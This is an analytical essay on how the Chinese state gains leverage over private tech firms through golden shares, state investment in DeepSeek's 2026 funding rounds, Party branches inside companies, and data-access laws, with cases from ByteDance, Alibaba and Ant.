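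European golden shares have legal limits. In 2002 and 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against those of Portugal, France, Spain and Britain because they restricted the free movement of capital. It accepted Belgium's because the government had to act by strict deadlines, on objective grounds, and subject to court review. A Chinese company can't count on a court to restrain the state in this way. Chinese golden shares also involve the state more in daily business, since they usually cover what a company publishes as well as who may own it.

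### From state newspapers to private apps

The Party first proposed special management shares for its own media. In November 2013 its Central Committee adopted a reform programme that included a plan to test them at important state media companies that were becoming ordinary corporations. Such a company could then sell shares to outsiders while the state kept control of what it printed, much as European governments kept a veto over companies they privatised.

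State bodies soon used the same device to buy into private companies. A January 2023 Financial Times article dates its common use at private news and content companies to 2015. In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups to ask for at least a 1% stake, a board seat and the right to review content. The CAC's rules on internet news, which took effect in June 2017, required online news services that met certain conditions to adopt special management shares, but left the details to be set later.

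| Firm | The stake | What documents show | What is less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | April 2020: 1% of Beijing Weimeng Technology, held by a company that the CAC's investment fund backs | Weibo's annual report: the holder names one of three directors and can veto some content and financing decisions | How the director has used the veto |
| ByteDance | April 2021: 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, held by WangTouZhongwen | Company articles: one of three directors, with special powers over content | How the director has used those powers |
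| Kuaishou (short video) | 2022: 1% of its main onshore company, held by the state-owned Beijing Radio and Television Station | Size and holder of the stake | Which special rights came with it |
| Alibaba | January 2023: 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, held by an entity under the CAC's fund | Business records: the stake and a new director called Zhou Mo | Whether this is the CAC official of the same name |
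| Tencent | Under discussion in January 2023 | Nothing at that date | Unnamed people described talks about one of its main Chinese subsidiaries |

After the ByteDance stake became public, investors and lawyers told The Information that Beijing wanted more oversight of all social media and news, and that Tencent, Alibaba and Kuaishou were likely to be next. Two unnamed people told the Financial Times that the Alibaba purchase was meant to give the CAC tighter control over content on the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb.

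### What ByteDance gave up

The ByteDance stake is the easiest to examine because the Financial Times saw the company's documents. Three state groups, including a fund connected to the CAC, together paid 2 million yuan for 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology. That price values the whole subsidiary at 200 million yuan, at a time when private investors valued ByteDance at well over $100 billion. The comparison exaggerates the discount, because a licensed company in the offshore structure normally pays out its profits as fees and is worth little by itself. Nobody would buy 1% of such a company for the income, so the state groups must have wanted the rights that came with the stake.

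The three groups hold their shares through a company called WangTouZhongwen, which may nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, a Party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary and had led study sessions on Xi at companies around the country. About ten years earlier he had posted on Weibo that his one wish was to "cut off the dog head" of liberal Chinese people with Western values. Under the company's articles, Wu can:

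- block the appointment or dismissal of the editor-in-chief, who heads censorship;
- chair a committee on content safety, or choose who chairs it;
- vote on strategy, investment, mergers, the distribution of profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives;
- call a board meeting whenever he wants one.

The other two directors can outvote Wu on some business matters, but they can't appoint an editor-in-chief without his approval. The Financial Times describes this as a right to appoint the chief censor, although the clause it quotes only gives him a veto. Zhang Yiming had promised in his 2018 apology to make an editor-in-chief responsible for content, and three years later the state had a veto over who held that job.

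ByteDance replied that the subsidiary held the licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao and had "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations". ByteDance had renamed the unit Douyin Information Service in 2022. Two unnamed people said the change was meant to separate Wu from the company's products abroad.

At a congressional hearing in March 2023, the Republican Dan Crenshaw asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, whether the Party controlled TikTok. Chew said no, and Crenshaw replied that the Chinese government held golden shares in TikTok's parent company, The Wire China reported. ByteDance was right on the legal point, because the state's shares are in a Chinese subsidiary whose articles bind only that subsidiary. Wu has no vote in the parent, which is a Cayman company.

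Despite the legal point, Beijing may still be able to influence TikTok, because ByteDance earned most of its money in China and officials could threaten that business whether or not they owned any shares. Crenshaw could have made a stronger case by leaving out the golden share and asking what ByteDance would lose in China if it refused an order about TikTok.

### What a board seat adds to a licence

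A sceptic would say that the state gained little by appointing a director. The CAC could already suspend Douyin or remove it from app stores without winning a boardroom vote, and Zhang had submitted to officials three years before Wu joined the board.

The board seat helps officials learn the company's plans early. An outside regulator usually learns of a new product when the public does, while a director sees investment plans beforehand. In the condition q × D > G, a director raises q, the chance that officials notice in time to act. D, the loss they can impose, was already very large.

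A director also makes it easy for the state to intervene in small ways. The state can refuse an editor-in-chief, and the public may never hear about it, whereas suspending Douyin would annoy hundreds of millions of users and some officials would have to justify it.

Companies seem to care who holds their golden shares, which suggests the shares are more than a formality. An unnamed person close to Tencent said the company was pushing for an entity from its home city, Shenzhen, to take the stake instead of the Beijing fund that had bought into the other platforms. Two other people said executives at the video site Bilibili wanted a state body from Shanghai. A city government that needs a company's taxes may be a more lenient shareholder than a fund under the CAC.

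### How much of China's venture money comes from the state

Golden shares cost the state almost nothing, while state investment funds spend large sums, mainly to build industries the leadership wants. Their spending has grown as private investors have retreated.

State-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to data from the research company Zerone reported in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). The figure counts money that investors promised to funds, before the funds had invested it, and covers the whole private-equity market, not just AI. It doesn't mean that the state owns 90% of Chinese start-ups or that officials chose the companies, because much of the money goes through privately managed funds.

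The state's share can also rise without any extra state spending. In an invented example, the state commits 79 billion yuan in a year and private investors commit 21 billion, so the state's share is 79%. If private investors later commit only 8 billion and the state again commits 79 billion, its share rises to 91%. According to Chen, both Western venture capital and private Chinese wealth have retreated, so some of the increase probably happened this way.

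When private money was plentiful, a start-up that disliked a state fund's conditions could go to another investor. Founders who now have only state funds to choose from depend on them more, although city funds in Hefei and Shenzhen may compete for the same company. DeepSeek was in a much stronger position because almost everyone wanted to invest in it.

### DeepSeek's first round, June 2026

Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund paid for DeepSeek until 2026. That April, he prepared for outside investors by raising his direct stake from 1% to 34%. Registry data then showed that he held an 84.29% economic interest and 100% of the votes, according to the World Journal article *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*. CIW's figure of 84% for his control after the June funding appears to be this earlier economic interest, so it understates his voting power.

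DeepSeek's first funding round raised about 51 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes speculation, before the round closed, that the state's chip investment fund would lead it. Unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint said a different state investor, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, had at one point planned to lead the round but ended up investing about $150 million. The government had set up this fund in early 2025 with about 60 billion yuan of capital, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain why it didn't invest more. Liang may have refused a larger sum, or the fund may have thought the price too high.

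The AI fund got different terms from everyone else. Private investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, got no votes and agreed not to sell for five years. The AI fund bought shares in DeepSeek directly, with votes and without the five-year restriction. The Information reported these details, which Reuters could not verify at the time. *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) reports that the private investors did get financial information and priority in later funding rounds, and that Liang's team checked the identity of the people behind each investing fund.

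In July the company registry listed two new shareholders, a partnership with about 8.52% and the AI fund with about 0.28%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). This confirms that the fund invested directly, but the reported voting terms still depend on unnamed sources.

### The October round and its state investors

DeepSeek raised about 105.5 billion yuan in its second funding round, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* put the sum at nearly $16 billion and reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined. In November, the registry showed that the money had gone into a second partnership with 31 new partners, which now held 17.265% of DeepSeek, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026).

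State investors supplied about 27% of the money in October, against 2% in June, according to 智东西's earlier summary of The Information's report. The registry makes it possible to check this. Tencent put in 10 billion yuan and holds 9.5653% of the partnership, so the whole partnership raised about 104.5 billion. At the same price, the registered shares of the main state investors work out as follows:

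- China Mobile: 8 billion yuan
- CITIC Securities: 8 billion
- A fund linked to the insurer China Life: 5 billion
- China Telecom: 3 billion
- Funds of the investment bank CICC: 2 billion

These add up to 26 billion. With 1 billion from the AI fund, the state's share is just under 26%, and counting a fund linked to the state-owned chipmaker SMIC would bring it to 27%. The true figure could be higher, since some of the private funds in the partnership may hold state money.

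None of the state investors in the partnership got a vote, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Chinese partnership law leaves the running of such a partnership to its managing partner, and the passive investors may not act for it. The managing partner here is a company called Hangzhou Chengce, and Liang owns 99% of it. China Mobile's money bought an indirect stake in DeepSeek of

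7.6522% × 17.265% ≈ 1.32%

and Liang casts the votes that go with it.

At least one state investor stayed out because its own requirements ruled out such a structure, according to people whom 杨 (2026) interviewed for *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. Others sought better terms through the funds they were investing in and were told there was almost no room to negotiate. DeepSeek also screened the names of would-be investors and rejected at least one. The company has not disclosed the amount or the terms, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

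The AI fund seems to have bought shares directly again. DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum its shareholders commit to the company, rose by 3,471,211 yuan, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The partnership took 3,438,974 yuan of that. The remaining 32,237 yuan is about 0.16% of the company, worth about 1 billion yuan at the new valuation, which is the sum the AI fund reportedly invested. The direct purchase is an inference from these figures, but it fits the report in 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* that the national fund was the exception to the rule on votes.

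On that assumption, and allowing for the dilution of the earlier stakes, the votes at DeepSeek look like this:

| Shareholder | Share of DeepSeek | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and a partnership he controls | about 75.3% | Liang |
| First-round partnership | about 7.0% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| Second-round partnership | 17.3% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| National AI fund | about 0.4% | The fund |

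The state investors in the second partnership have a combined economic interest of over 4%, about ten times the AI fund's, but no say. Liang's economic interest has fallen to an estimated 67.42%, but he still casts more than 99% of the votes.

### What a 0.4% vote is worth

The AI fund doesn't have enough votes to block any decision. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for the most important decisions, such as a merger or a change to the articles of association, so a shareholder needs more than a third of the votes to stop one. CIW argues that the fund's vote still matters because it makes Beijing the only outside party with any formal standing, so companies doing business with DeepSeek are in effect dealing with both Liang and the state. CIW also writes that Beijing got the only outside "seat", but the news reports mention votes and don't mention a board seat.

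CIW's argument is stronger on information than on votes. DeepSeek is a limited liability company, so any direct shareholder, however small, may read the minutes of shareholder meetings, the board's resolutions and the financial reports, and may ask to inspect the accounts. The fund must also receive notice of shareholder meetings. Officials would learn about the company's finances and formal decisions through these rights, but little about what an unreleased model can do unless the board had discussed it.

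The fund may have unreported special rights. ByteDance's 1% would have given the state little power without the clauses in the company's articles of association that gave Wu his powers. If DeepSeek's articles contain similar clauses, the fund's 0.4% could matter a great deal. On the reported terms, though, the AI fund has an ordinary minority stake with better conditions than the private investors got, not a golden share.

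Liang's control could also suit the Party. Officials who want something from DeepSeek have to persuade or frighten only him, and no foreign shareholder or hostile board can overrule him once he agrees. But if he refuses, nobody inside the company can overrule him either. The state would have to pressure him from outside, as it did with Ant, where regulators got Jack Ma to give up control even though the state lacked the shares to vote him out.

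State investment can make a company dependent on the state even when it brings no vote. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud computing to businesses across the country, and DeepSeek may want them as partners. A company that has raised 27% of a round from state investors may also need them in the next one. But DeepSeek had more offers in October than it could accept, so losing an investor who refused its terms would have done Liang little harm. State investors had to accept the same terms as Tencent to get a share.

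This outcome may mean that Beijing does not care about votes because licences, chips and travel bans already give it enough leverage over Liang, or that it valued DeepSeek too much to upset him over the terms. DeepSeek's planned stock market listing could help show which explanation is right, because a prospectus would have to disclose who controls the company and any special voting rights. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities, one of its new investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports market talk of an application at the end of 2026 and a debut in 2027.

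Listing could also weaken the AI fund's position. DeepSeek would have to become a joint-stock company, in which only shareholders with at least 3% have a legal right to inspect the accounts, unless the articles of association set a lower threshold. To keep even its current access, the state would have to ask Liang for a clause that grants it.

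## Party organisations inside private firms

Even in companies in which the state owns no shares, many employees are Party members, and under Chinese law they are expected to organise at work. Scholars disagree about whether these Party organisations let the Party give orders, help it gather information, or mainly let companies display loyalty.

### When a company must have one

The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires companies to have a Party organisation in line with the Party constitution and to provide "necessary conditions" for its activities. The Party's 2018 trial regulations on branch work require a branch wherever three or more full members work, and normally cap each branch at 50 members. Larger companies have several branches under a Party committee, and companies with too few members can share a branch with neighbouring companies.

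The Company Law has mentioned Party organisations since 1993, and *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025) dates the duty to set them up to a 2005 amendment. The law sets no fine for a company that has no Party organisation, so officials depend on persuasion and on the company's wish to stay on good terms with them.

Employees apply to join the Party, the branch votes on each applicant, and a higher Party body approves the choice. New members spend a year on probation, during which they cannot vote. The latest version of the Party constitution (Wenhui Bao, 2022) requires every member to belong to a branch whatever their rank, so a chief executive who is a member has to attend its meetings. Members who stop attending, paying dues or doing Party work for six months without good reason lose their membership.

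In an ordinary month the branch committee meets once, small groups study speeches and documents, and all members spend a set day on Party activities, such as a lecture or volunteer work. Members elect the secretary, usually for three years. The Party committee above the branch, often that of a city district or an industrial park, approves the result and can send its own secretary instead. Members pay dues of up to 2% of their wages. The company usually provides a room, working time and some money, and can deduct this spending from its taxable profit up to 1% of its payroll.

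### How a private branch differs from a state firm's committee

The Party's constitution gives its organisations different powers in state-owned and private firms (Communist Party of China, 2017). In a state-owned firm, the Party committee leads, and it discusses and decides major matters. In a private firm, the Party organisation guides and monitors the company's compliance with the law, leads the trade union and promotes the company's "healthy development".

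| | State-owned firm | Private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Major business decisions | The Party committee deliberates before the board votes | The branch has no legal right to deliberate |
| Senior managers | The Party selects them | The owners and the board select them |
| Articles of association | Must include the Party's role | May include it |

If a state mining company wants to buy a copper mine, its Party committee discusses the purchase first, and the board votes knowing the committee's view. A private company can buy the mine without telling its Party branch. But the Company Law requires every company to hear its trade union before a restructuring or bankruptcy. Since the Party organisation leads the union, the branch could learn of such plans through the union, but the branch could not block them.

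The 2022 revision of the Party's constitution further widened the role of its committees in state firms by putting them in charge of united front work, the Party's effort to win over people outside it, according to the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy. The securities regulator's 2018 governance code kept the distinction between state and private firms. It requires listed companies to establish Party organisations, but requires only state-controlled ones to write Party-building into their articles of association, according to the shareholder adviser Glass Lewis.

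### How many companies have one

The Party's personnel department has published figures for private companies in its annual bulletins.

| End of year | Private companies with a Party organisation | Official share of private companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.63 million | 58% |
| 2015 | 1.60 million | 52% |
| 2017 | 1.88 million | 73% |
| 2018 | 1.59 million | Not given |

The percentages are misleading. If 1.88 million companies were 73% of the total in 2017, the total was about 2.6 million. China had over 27 million registered private companies that year, so the department must have left out most small ones. Coverage of all registered private companies was about 7%. The drop in 2018 probably reflects a change in how the department counted, since 300,000 companies are unlikely to have dissolved their branches in one year.

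Von Carnap reports 1.6 million Party cells in private companies by 2023, average coverage above 90%, and an expert estimate of nearly 100% in technology. The 1.6 million appears to be the official total for all companies, including state-owned ones. It also counts organisations rather than companies, and one large company can have hundreds. The high percentages are plausible for large firms, which nearly always employ the three Party members needed to form a cell. None of these figures measures whether a branch does anything beyond holding meetings.

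### The 2020 guideline

In late December 2019 the Party and the cabinet publicly called on private companies to establish Party organisations. On 15 September 2020, less than six weeks before Jack Ma's speech in Shanghai, the General Office of the CCP Central Committee published its *Opinions on Strengthening the United Front Work of the Private Economy*. It calls private businesspeople "our people" and tells Party departments to train a core group of them who are "reliable and useful at critical moments". It also calls for stronger Party-building in private companies and for guiding them towards a "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics".

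CSIS's *The Chinese Communist Party Targets the Private Sector* treats the guideline as part of an effort to formalise Party control of business. China Brief's *The CCP's New Directives for United Front Work in Private Enterprises* expects Party bodies to supervise companies more directly. This concern is reasonable because the phrase about Chinese characteristics comes from the reform of state firms, where it means giving the Party committee a formal place in management. The European Chamber (2020), which represents European companies in China, also reported that some foreign companies, mostly in joint ventures with state firms, were pressed in late 2017 to give the Party a role in their decisions.

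But the guideline gives branches in private companies no vote or veto, and it sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Its instructions are for Party officials, though two could affect founders. Before officials give an entrepreneur a political post, such as a seat in a legislature, they must consult the Party organisation in the entrepreneur's company, as the rules provide. Officials must also clean up entrepreneurs' clubs that lack the right registration, and supervise entrepreneurs' forums and salons. These controls make it harder for founders to combine against the state, which Emerson thought was one way a weaker side could reduce its disadvantage.

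### Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the AI start-ups

Alibaba had about 200 Party branches with more than 7,000 members by 2018, according to von Carnap. Those members were roughly one in ten of the 66,000 people Alibaba employed that spring. He writes that ByteDance resisted at first but had a Party committee before Zhang Yiming promised in 2018 to strengthen Party-building.

At all three large platforms, the Party secretary in those years was a senior executive. Alibaba's was Shao Xiaofeng, a former police detective who became its chief risk officer. Tencent's was Guo Kaitian, a senior vice-president, and ByteDance's was Zhang Fuping, a vice-president who also oversaw content. Their companies paid them and could dismiss them from their jobs, so they had reason to protect the companies from the Party as well as to represent the Party within them.

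Little is publicly known about Party organisations at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. All three recruit from China's best universities, where many students join the Party, so each firm very probably has at least three Party members, enough that it must form a branch. That does not show what the branch does.

### What companies wrote into their charters

*Party Building or Noisy Signaling* (Lin and Milhaupt 2021) provides the best evidence on what private firms concede to the Party. In 2015 the Party told state-owned firms to write its role into their articles of association, and in 2017 officials circulated a template of ten clauses. The policy did not apply to private firms. Lin and Milhaupt searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2015 to 2018, checked the articles and minutes by hand, and recorded which clauses each company had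 adopted.

About 90% of state-owned firms amended their articles, and so did nearly 6% of private firms. The private adopters chose mostly symbolic clauses.

| Clause | State-owned adopters | Private adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a Party committee | nearly 100% | 99% |
| Fund Party activities | 90% | 80% |
| Board consults the committee before major decisions | 74% | 37% |
| Party may nominate directors and managers | 66% | 23% |
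| Chairman is also Party secretary | 34% | 5% |

At 37% of private adopters, the board must consult the party committee. That is about 53 companies, or 2% of all the private firms in the sample. Lin and Milhaupt still consider these clauses a threat to those boards' independence.

Politically connected private firms were more likely to adopt Party-building clauses in their charters. Lin and Milhaupt counted a firm as connected if a director or the chief executive had held a government or Party post of at least division rank, a middle level of the bureaucracy. Their averages imply that about 8% of connected private firms adopted clauses, against about 4% of the others. Connections had little effect on which clauses a firm chose, and Lin and Milhaupt conclude that many private firms were sending a "noisy" signal of loyalty. Private firms in which the state directly held more shares adopted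 more clauses, especially on personnel, possibly because a state shareholder asked for them.

Lin and Milhaupt warn against dismissing the policy as rhetoric, because officials and state firms took it seriously. In January 2017 shareholders of Tianjin Real Estate Development, a state-controlled company, did not approve the clauses by the required two-thirds majority. Officials then suspended such votes at firms where the state owned less than two-thirds. The company held another vote in May, and shareholders approved the clauses almost unanimously.

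Information technology had one of the lowest adoption rates of any industry, at 16%. This could reflect how few of its firms are state-owned, so it does not show that technology founders were more defiant. If state firms adopt at 90% and private firms at 6%, an industry in which one firm in eight is state-owned would reach about 16% even if its private firms adopted at the average rate. The sample also leaves out Alibaba and Tencent, which are listed elsewhere, and ByteDance, which is unlisted. It ends before the guideline and the platform campaign, either of which could have made private firms more willing to adopt.

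Chinese economists who compare private firms with and without Party organisations have often found that workers get better contracts and insurance in firms that have one. Some also report that these firms spend more on research. These comparisons are weak evidence that Party organisations cause the differences, since larger and better-run companies are more likely both to have one and to treat their staff well. A more convincing study would follow companies that had just reached three Party members and compare them with similar companies that had two.

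### Command, information or protection

If Party branches could command private firms, companies with strong branches should sometimes drop profitable plans because the branch objected. Committees in state firms do have this power, and private firms whose boards must consult the committee have accepted part of it. There is less evidence of it at the big platforms. Alibaba had its 200 branches while it was still imposing exclusive deals on merchants, and Ma was a Party member when he publicly attacked the regulators. His companies changed their behaviour only after fines and a halted listing.

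Party branches may help the state learn what companies are doing, which USCC says is harder than directing them. Party members work in every department and see plans that regulators do not. If branches pass on what members see, officials should act sooner at companies with active branches, and on facts that only insiders knew. The platform cases provide no example of this. In Alibaba's case, officials already knew of the exclusive dealing from JD.com's complaint. A branch reports to the Party committee above it, which may be an industrial park's, and a park official may not understand the significance of an unreleased product or know whom to tell.

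The remaining possibility is that companies form branches to protect themselves. Founders who expect trouble would then strengthen Party work soon after a competitor's punishment, and officials would treat them more gently afterwards, while the business stayed the same. But a gesture can only identify loyal firms if

cost to a loyal firm < benefit < cost to a disloyal firm

In an invented example, officials' goodwill is worth 1 million yuan to a company. A clause praising the Party constitution costs any company 50,000 yuan in legal fees, so loyal and disloyal companies both adopt it and officials learn nothing. A duty to consult the Party committee might cost a loyal company 200,000 yuan in delays but cost 3 million yuan for a company whose founder expects to clash with officials, so only the loyal company accepts it. Most private companies that adopted Party clauses chose the cheap kind,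 so officials had little reason to trust them more for it.

Better disclosure would help settle the question. In a comment letter to the US securities regulator, Lin and Milhaupt argued that companies should reveal which directors also sit on the internal Party committee. Committee minutes, and the dates when companies formed or enlarged their committees, would be even more useful, but companies rarely publish either.

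The little evidence about AI laboratories is consistent with founders accepting party branches for protection. A branch places almost no burden on a founder, and not having one might attract attention. The evidence fits poorly with the party using branches to command firms, at least at DeepSeek, where a party secretary on Liang Wenfeng's payroll could not overrule him.

The state's strongest reason to want an active Party branch in a laboratory is to get information. Officials can learn little about an unreleased model from the CAC's register or from holding shares in the company, but a Party member on the training team would know what it can do. No public evidence shows that officials use branches this way, and researchers who suspected it would probably say less in front of colleagues in the Party.

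Party membership could also matter if officials removed a founder, because they would need engineers to keep the models running. Engineers who are Party members have sworn to carry out the Party's decisions, so officials could order them to stay at work, and those who refused would risk expulsion from the Party. Nobody knows how many would obey, because officials have not yet tried to take an AI laboratory away from its founder.

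## What the state can demand of company data

If officials can order a laboratory to hand over its files, they do not need a Party member on its training team. Three Chinese laws let police and intelligence officers demand help or data from companies. The written penalties for refusing are small. Ant shared its lending records with other lenders because the central bank threatened its business, not because of any of these laws.

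### Three laws, article by article

Of the laws the state can use to demand company data, the National Intelligence Law (2017) is the best known abroad. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "according to law", and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies demand "necessary" help, and Article 5 lists those bodies as the state security organs and the intelligence arms of the police and the military. A bank regulator or the Cyberspace Administration of China therefore can't invoke this law for its own purposes.

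Neither Article 7 nor Article 14 mentions data or prescribes how officers must make a request. Under Article 16, officers who have approval and show identification may enter restricted premises, question people, and consult or take files and objects. Under Article 17, they can requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and install their own equipment on a site if necessary, but they must pay for what they use.

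Article 28 punishes obstruction with a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. It sets no penalty for declining to help, though an officer could call a refusal obstruction. The law also forbids officers to abuse their powers or leak trade secrets, and anyone can report violations to other officials.

Article 30 of the amended Cybersecurity Law requires "network operators" to give police and state security organs technical support in protecting national security and investigating crime (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, so the term covers AI laboratories. The article doesn't define technical support or set a procedure.

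The 2016 version fined companies 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for persistently refusing this support. CSET's translation of the amended law does not include this penalty, but lawmakers probably kept it. The amending decision, reproduced in *中国サイバーセキュリティ法の改正について* (2025), a note by the Japanese trade-security centre CISTEC, moves only one item out of the old penalty article, the one on failing to delete banned content. It also renumbers the old Article 75 as Article 77, which is consistent only if the rest of the penalty article remains as Article 70.

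Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, police and state security organs that need data to protect national security or investigate a crime must follow "strict approval procedures", and companies must cooperate. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* described the draft version of this article as a possible step towards narrowing the intelligence law. However, the article leaves the details to other rules. In ordinary criminal cases, police rules from 2019 let the head of the investigating unit approve a written notice listing the data a company must supply, without a judge's signature.

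| Law | Who may ask | For what | Procedure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Law, Articles 7 and 14 | State security, police and military intelligence | "Necessary" help with intelligence work | None in these articles; approval and identification to enter premises or take files | For obstruction, up to 15 days' detention or prosecution |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Police and state security | Technical support | None stated | Probably still 50,000–500,000 yuan for persistent refusal |
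| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Police and state security | Data for national security or a criminal case | "Strict approval" under other rules | 50,000–500,000 yuan; 10,000–100,000 for responsible managers |

Legally, a company may refuse a data request that comes from a body without the authority to make it, serves a purpose the law does not allow, or lacks the required approval. But the company would have trouble proving any of these grounds, because officers can treat the reasons for an intelligence request as secret.

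A fine of 500,000 yuan is trivial for ByteDance or Alibaba. If the fine were the whole loss D in the condition q × D > G, a large platform could refuse whenever its data was worth more than the fine. Platforms that comply must be afraid of something else, such as detention of their managers or trouble with the regulators who license them.

### Requests, bulk transfers and direct access

Answering a request means supplying records about a particular person or case. There is strong evidence that companies do this, and it predates all three laws. In 2004 Yahoo gave Chinese police information about the journalist Shi Tao's email account, and in 2005 a court cited it when sentencing him to ten years in prison. Chinese courts now regularly use chat logs and payment records as evidence, but these don't always come from the platform. In April 2018 discipline inspectors in Anhui reported that they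 had recovered a suspect's deleted WeChat messages. Tencent replied that it did not store users' chats, so the inspectors may have got the messages from a phone.

Bulk transfer means routinely sending officials a whole category of records. None of the three laws creates a general duty to do this, but rules for particular industries require it. Since mid-2018, payments that Alipay and WeChat Pay make from customers' bank accounts have had to pass through NetsUnion, a clearing house set up under the central bank, which can therefore follow the money between institutions. Ride-hailing companies must send trip and location data to a government system. A transfer rule is weak evidence that officials receive the data, because companies have not always obeyed. In August 2018, transport officials in Guangdong publicly complained that Didi would not connect its data.

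Direct access means officials can search a company's systems without asking each time. Its clearest legal basis is the Anti-Terrorism Law of 2015, which requires internet companies to provide "technical interfaces" and help with decryption in terrorism cases. The police ministry also announced in 2015 that it would open offices inside major internet companies. Officers based there can get information faster, but may still have to ask the staff for it.

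There is much less evidence that officials can freely search a company's databases. Yintao Yu, a former ByteDance executive, claimed in a 2023 lawsuit that a Party committee inside the company had a credential giving it access to all the company's data. ByteDance denied this. Yu was suing over his dismissal and had money at stake, so his claim alone is weak evidence.

Chinese scholars have also worried about such access. *《网络安全法(草案二次审议稿)》第27条修改建议* (崔, 李 and 韩, 2016) proposed changes to the draft Cybersecurity Law because a duty to help with decryption brings the power to investigate into conflict with the secrecy of communications. It proposed that the principles of necessity and proportionality govern that duty, but the article lawmakers adopted contains neither.

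### The fight over credit data

Lenders want to know whether a borrower already owes money elsewhere, but the central bank's credit registry covered bank loans and had little information on people who borrowed only online. In January 2015 the central bank told eight companies, including units of Ant and Tencent, to prepare to run personal credit bureaus. It licensed none of them, partly because each wanted to keep its data to itself.

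In 2018 it instead licensed a single joint company, Baihang. A state-backed industry association held 36%, and the eight companies held 8% each. Ant and Tencent were thus shareholders in a bureau that needed their lending data. In September 2019 the press reported, citing unnamed people, that both had refused to provide it.

The companies had good commercial reasons to withhold their data from Baihang, the credit bureau. Ant's repayment records let it choose borrowers better than its competitors could. If it had shared them, it would have lost that advantage in return for 8% of the bureau's profits. No law clearly required Ant to share them. Regulations from 2013 made lenders report to the central bank's own registry, but Baihang was a commercial company. The intelligence law didn't help the central bank either, because a credit bureau doesn't do intelligence work.

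The central bank got its way after the halted listing gave it control over what Ant could do next. Regulators summoned Ant in December 2020 and April 2021 and told it both times to get a licence for its credit-scoring business. In April they also told it to end its "information monopoly". Later that month they summoned Tencent and a dozen other platforms and made similar demands. In July 2021 the central bank told platforms to stop sending personal data directly to banks and to send it through a licensed credit bureau instead. This order threatened Ant's whole lending business, so Ant had much more to lose by refusing than in 2019.

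Ant made two concessions. In September 2021 its consumer-credit service, Huabei, announced that it was reporting users' loans to the central bank's registry, and users who did not agree could lose the service. In November the central bank accepted a licence application from a new credit bureau, Qiantang, in which Ant and a tourism company owned by Zhejiang province each held 35%. Two smaller state-linked companies held 6.5% each, bringing the state side's total to about 48%. The central bank granted the licence roughly three years later.

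Ant also got better terms than in 2018, with 35% of the new bureau instead of 8% of the old one. But pressure seems to have mattered more than the larger share, since Ant gave its Huabei records to the central bank's registry in the middle of its rectification without getting any shares in return. The evidence of pressure is less clear for Tencent, because its online lender, WeBank, is a licensed bank and already had to report its loans to the registry.

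### Does the wording of the intelligence law matter?

Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, regards the law's duties as open-ended and ill-defined, and thinks it moves China's security legislation from defence towards offence. The vague wording supports him, since officers can decide for themselves what help is "necessary". Because of secrecy, a company could also comply without its customers ever finding out. Tanner's argument is more careful than the view of many foreign politicians, who believe the law alone settles what the state can demand. A Canadian member of parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca, said it compels all Chinese nationals, at home and abroad, to collaborate with state agents on request.

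But politicians have claimed more than the text supports. Article 7 requires help "according to law" and doesn't specify whether that duty applies to citizens abroad. Article 10, which the member of parliament also cited, lets intelligence agencies work abroad but imposes no duty on citizens.

The telecoms company Huawei relied on the text when foreign governments questioned whether its equipment was safe. In 2018 its Beijing law firm, Zhong Lun, gave an opinion that Chinese law did not require Huawei to install backdoors, which would give officials hidden access to data. Lawyers interviewed by the Financial Times were sceptical. Lester Ross, a partner at the American firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the reasoning "disingenuous" because it avoided the question of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Wang Congwei, of the Beijing firm Jingshi, said Huawei could not refuse a request.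 Zhong Lun replied that the law does not compel "malicious activities".

Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* also questions the opinion's independence, because the law firm's managing partner was deputy secretary of the firm's Party organisation. Huawei had the London firm Clifford Chance review the opinion, but the review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

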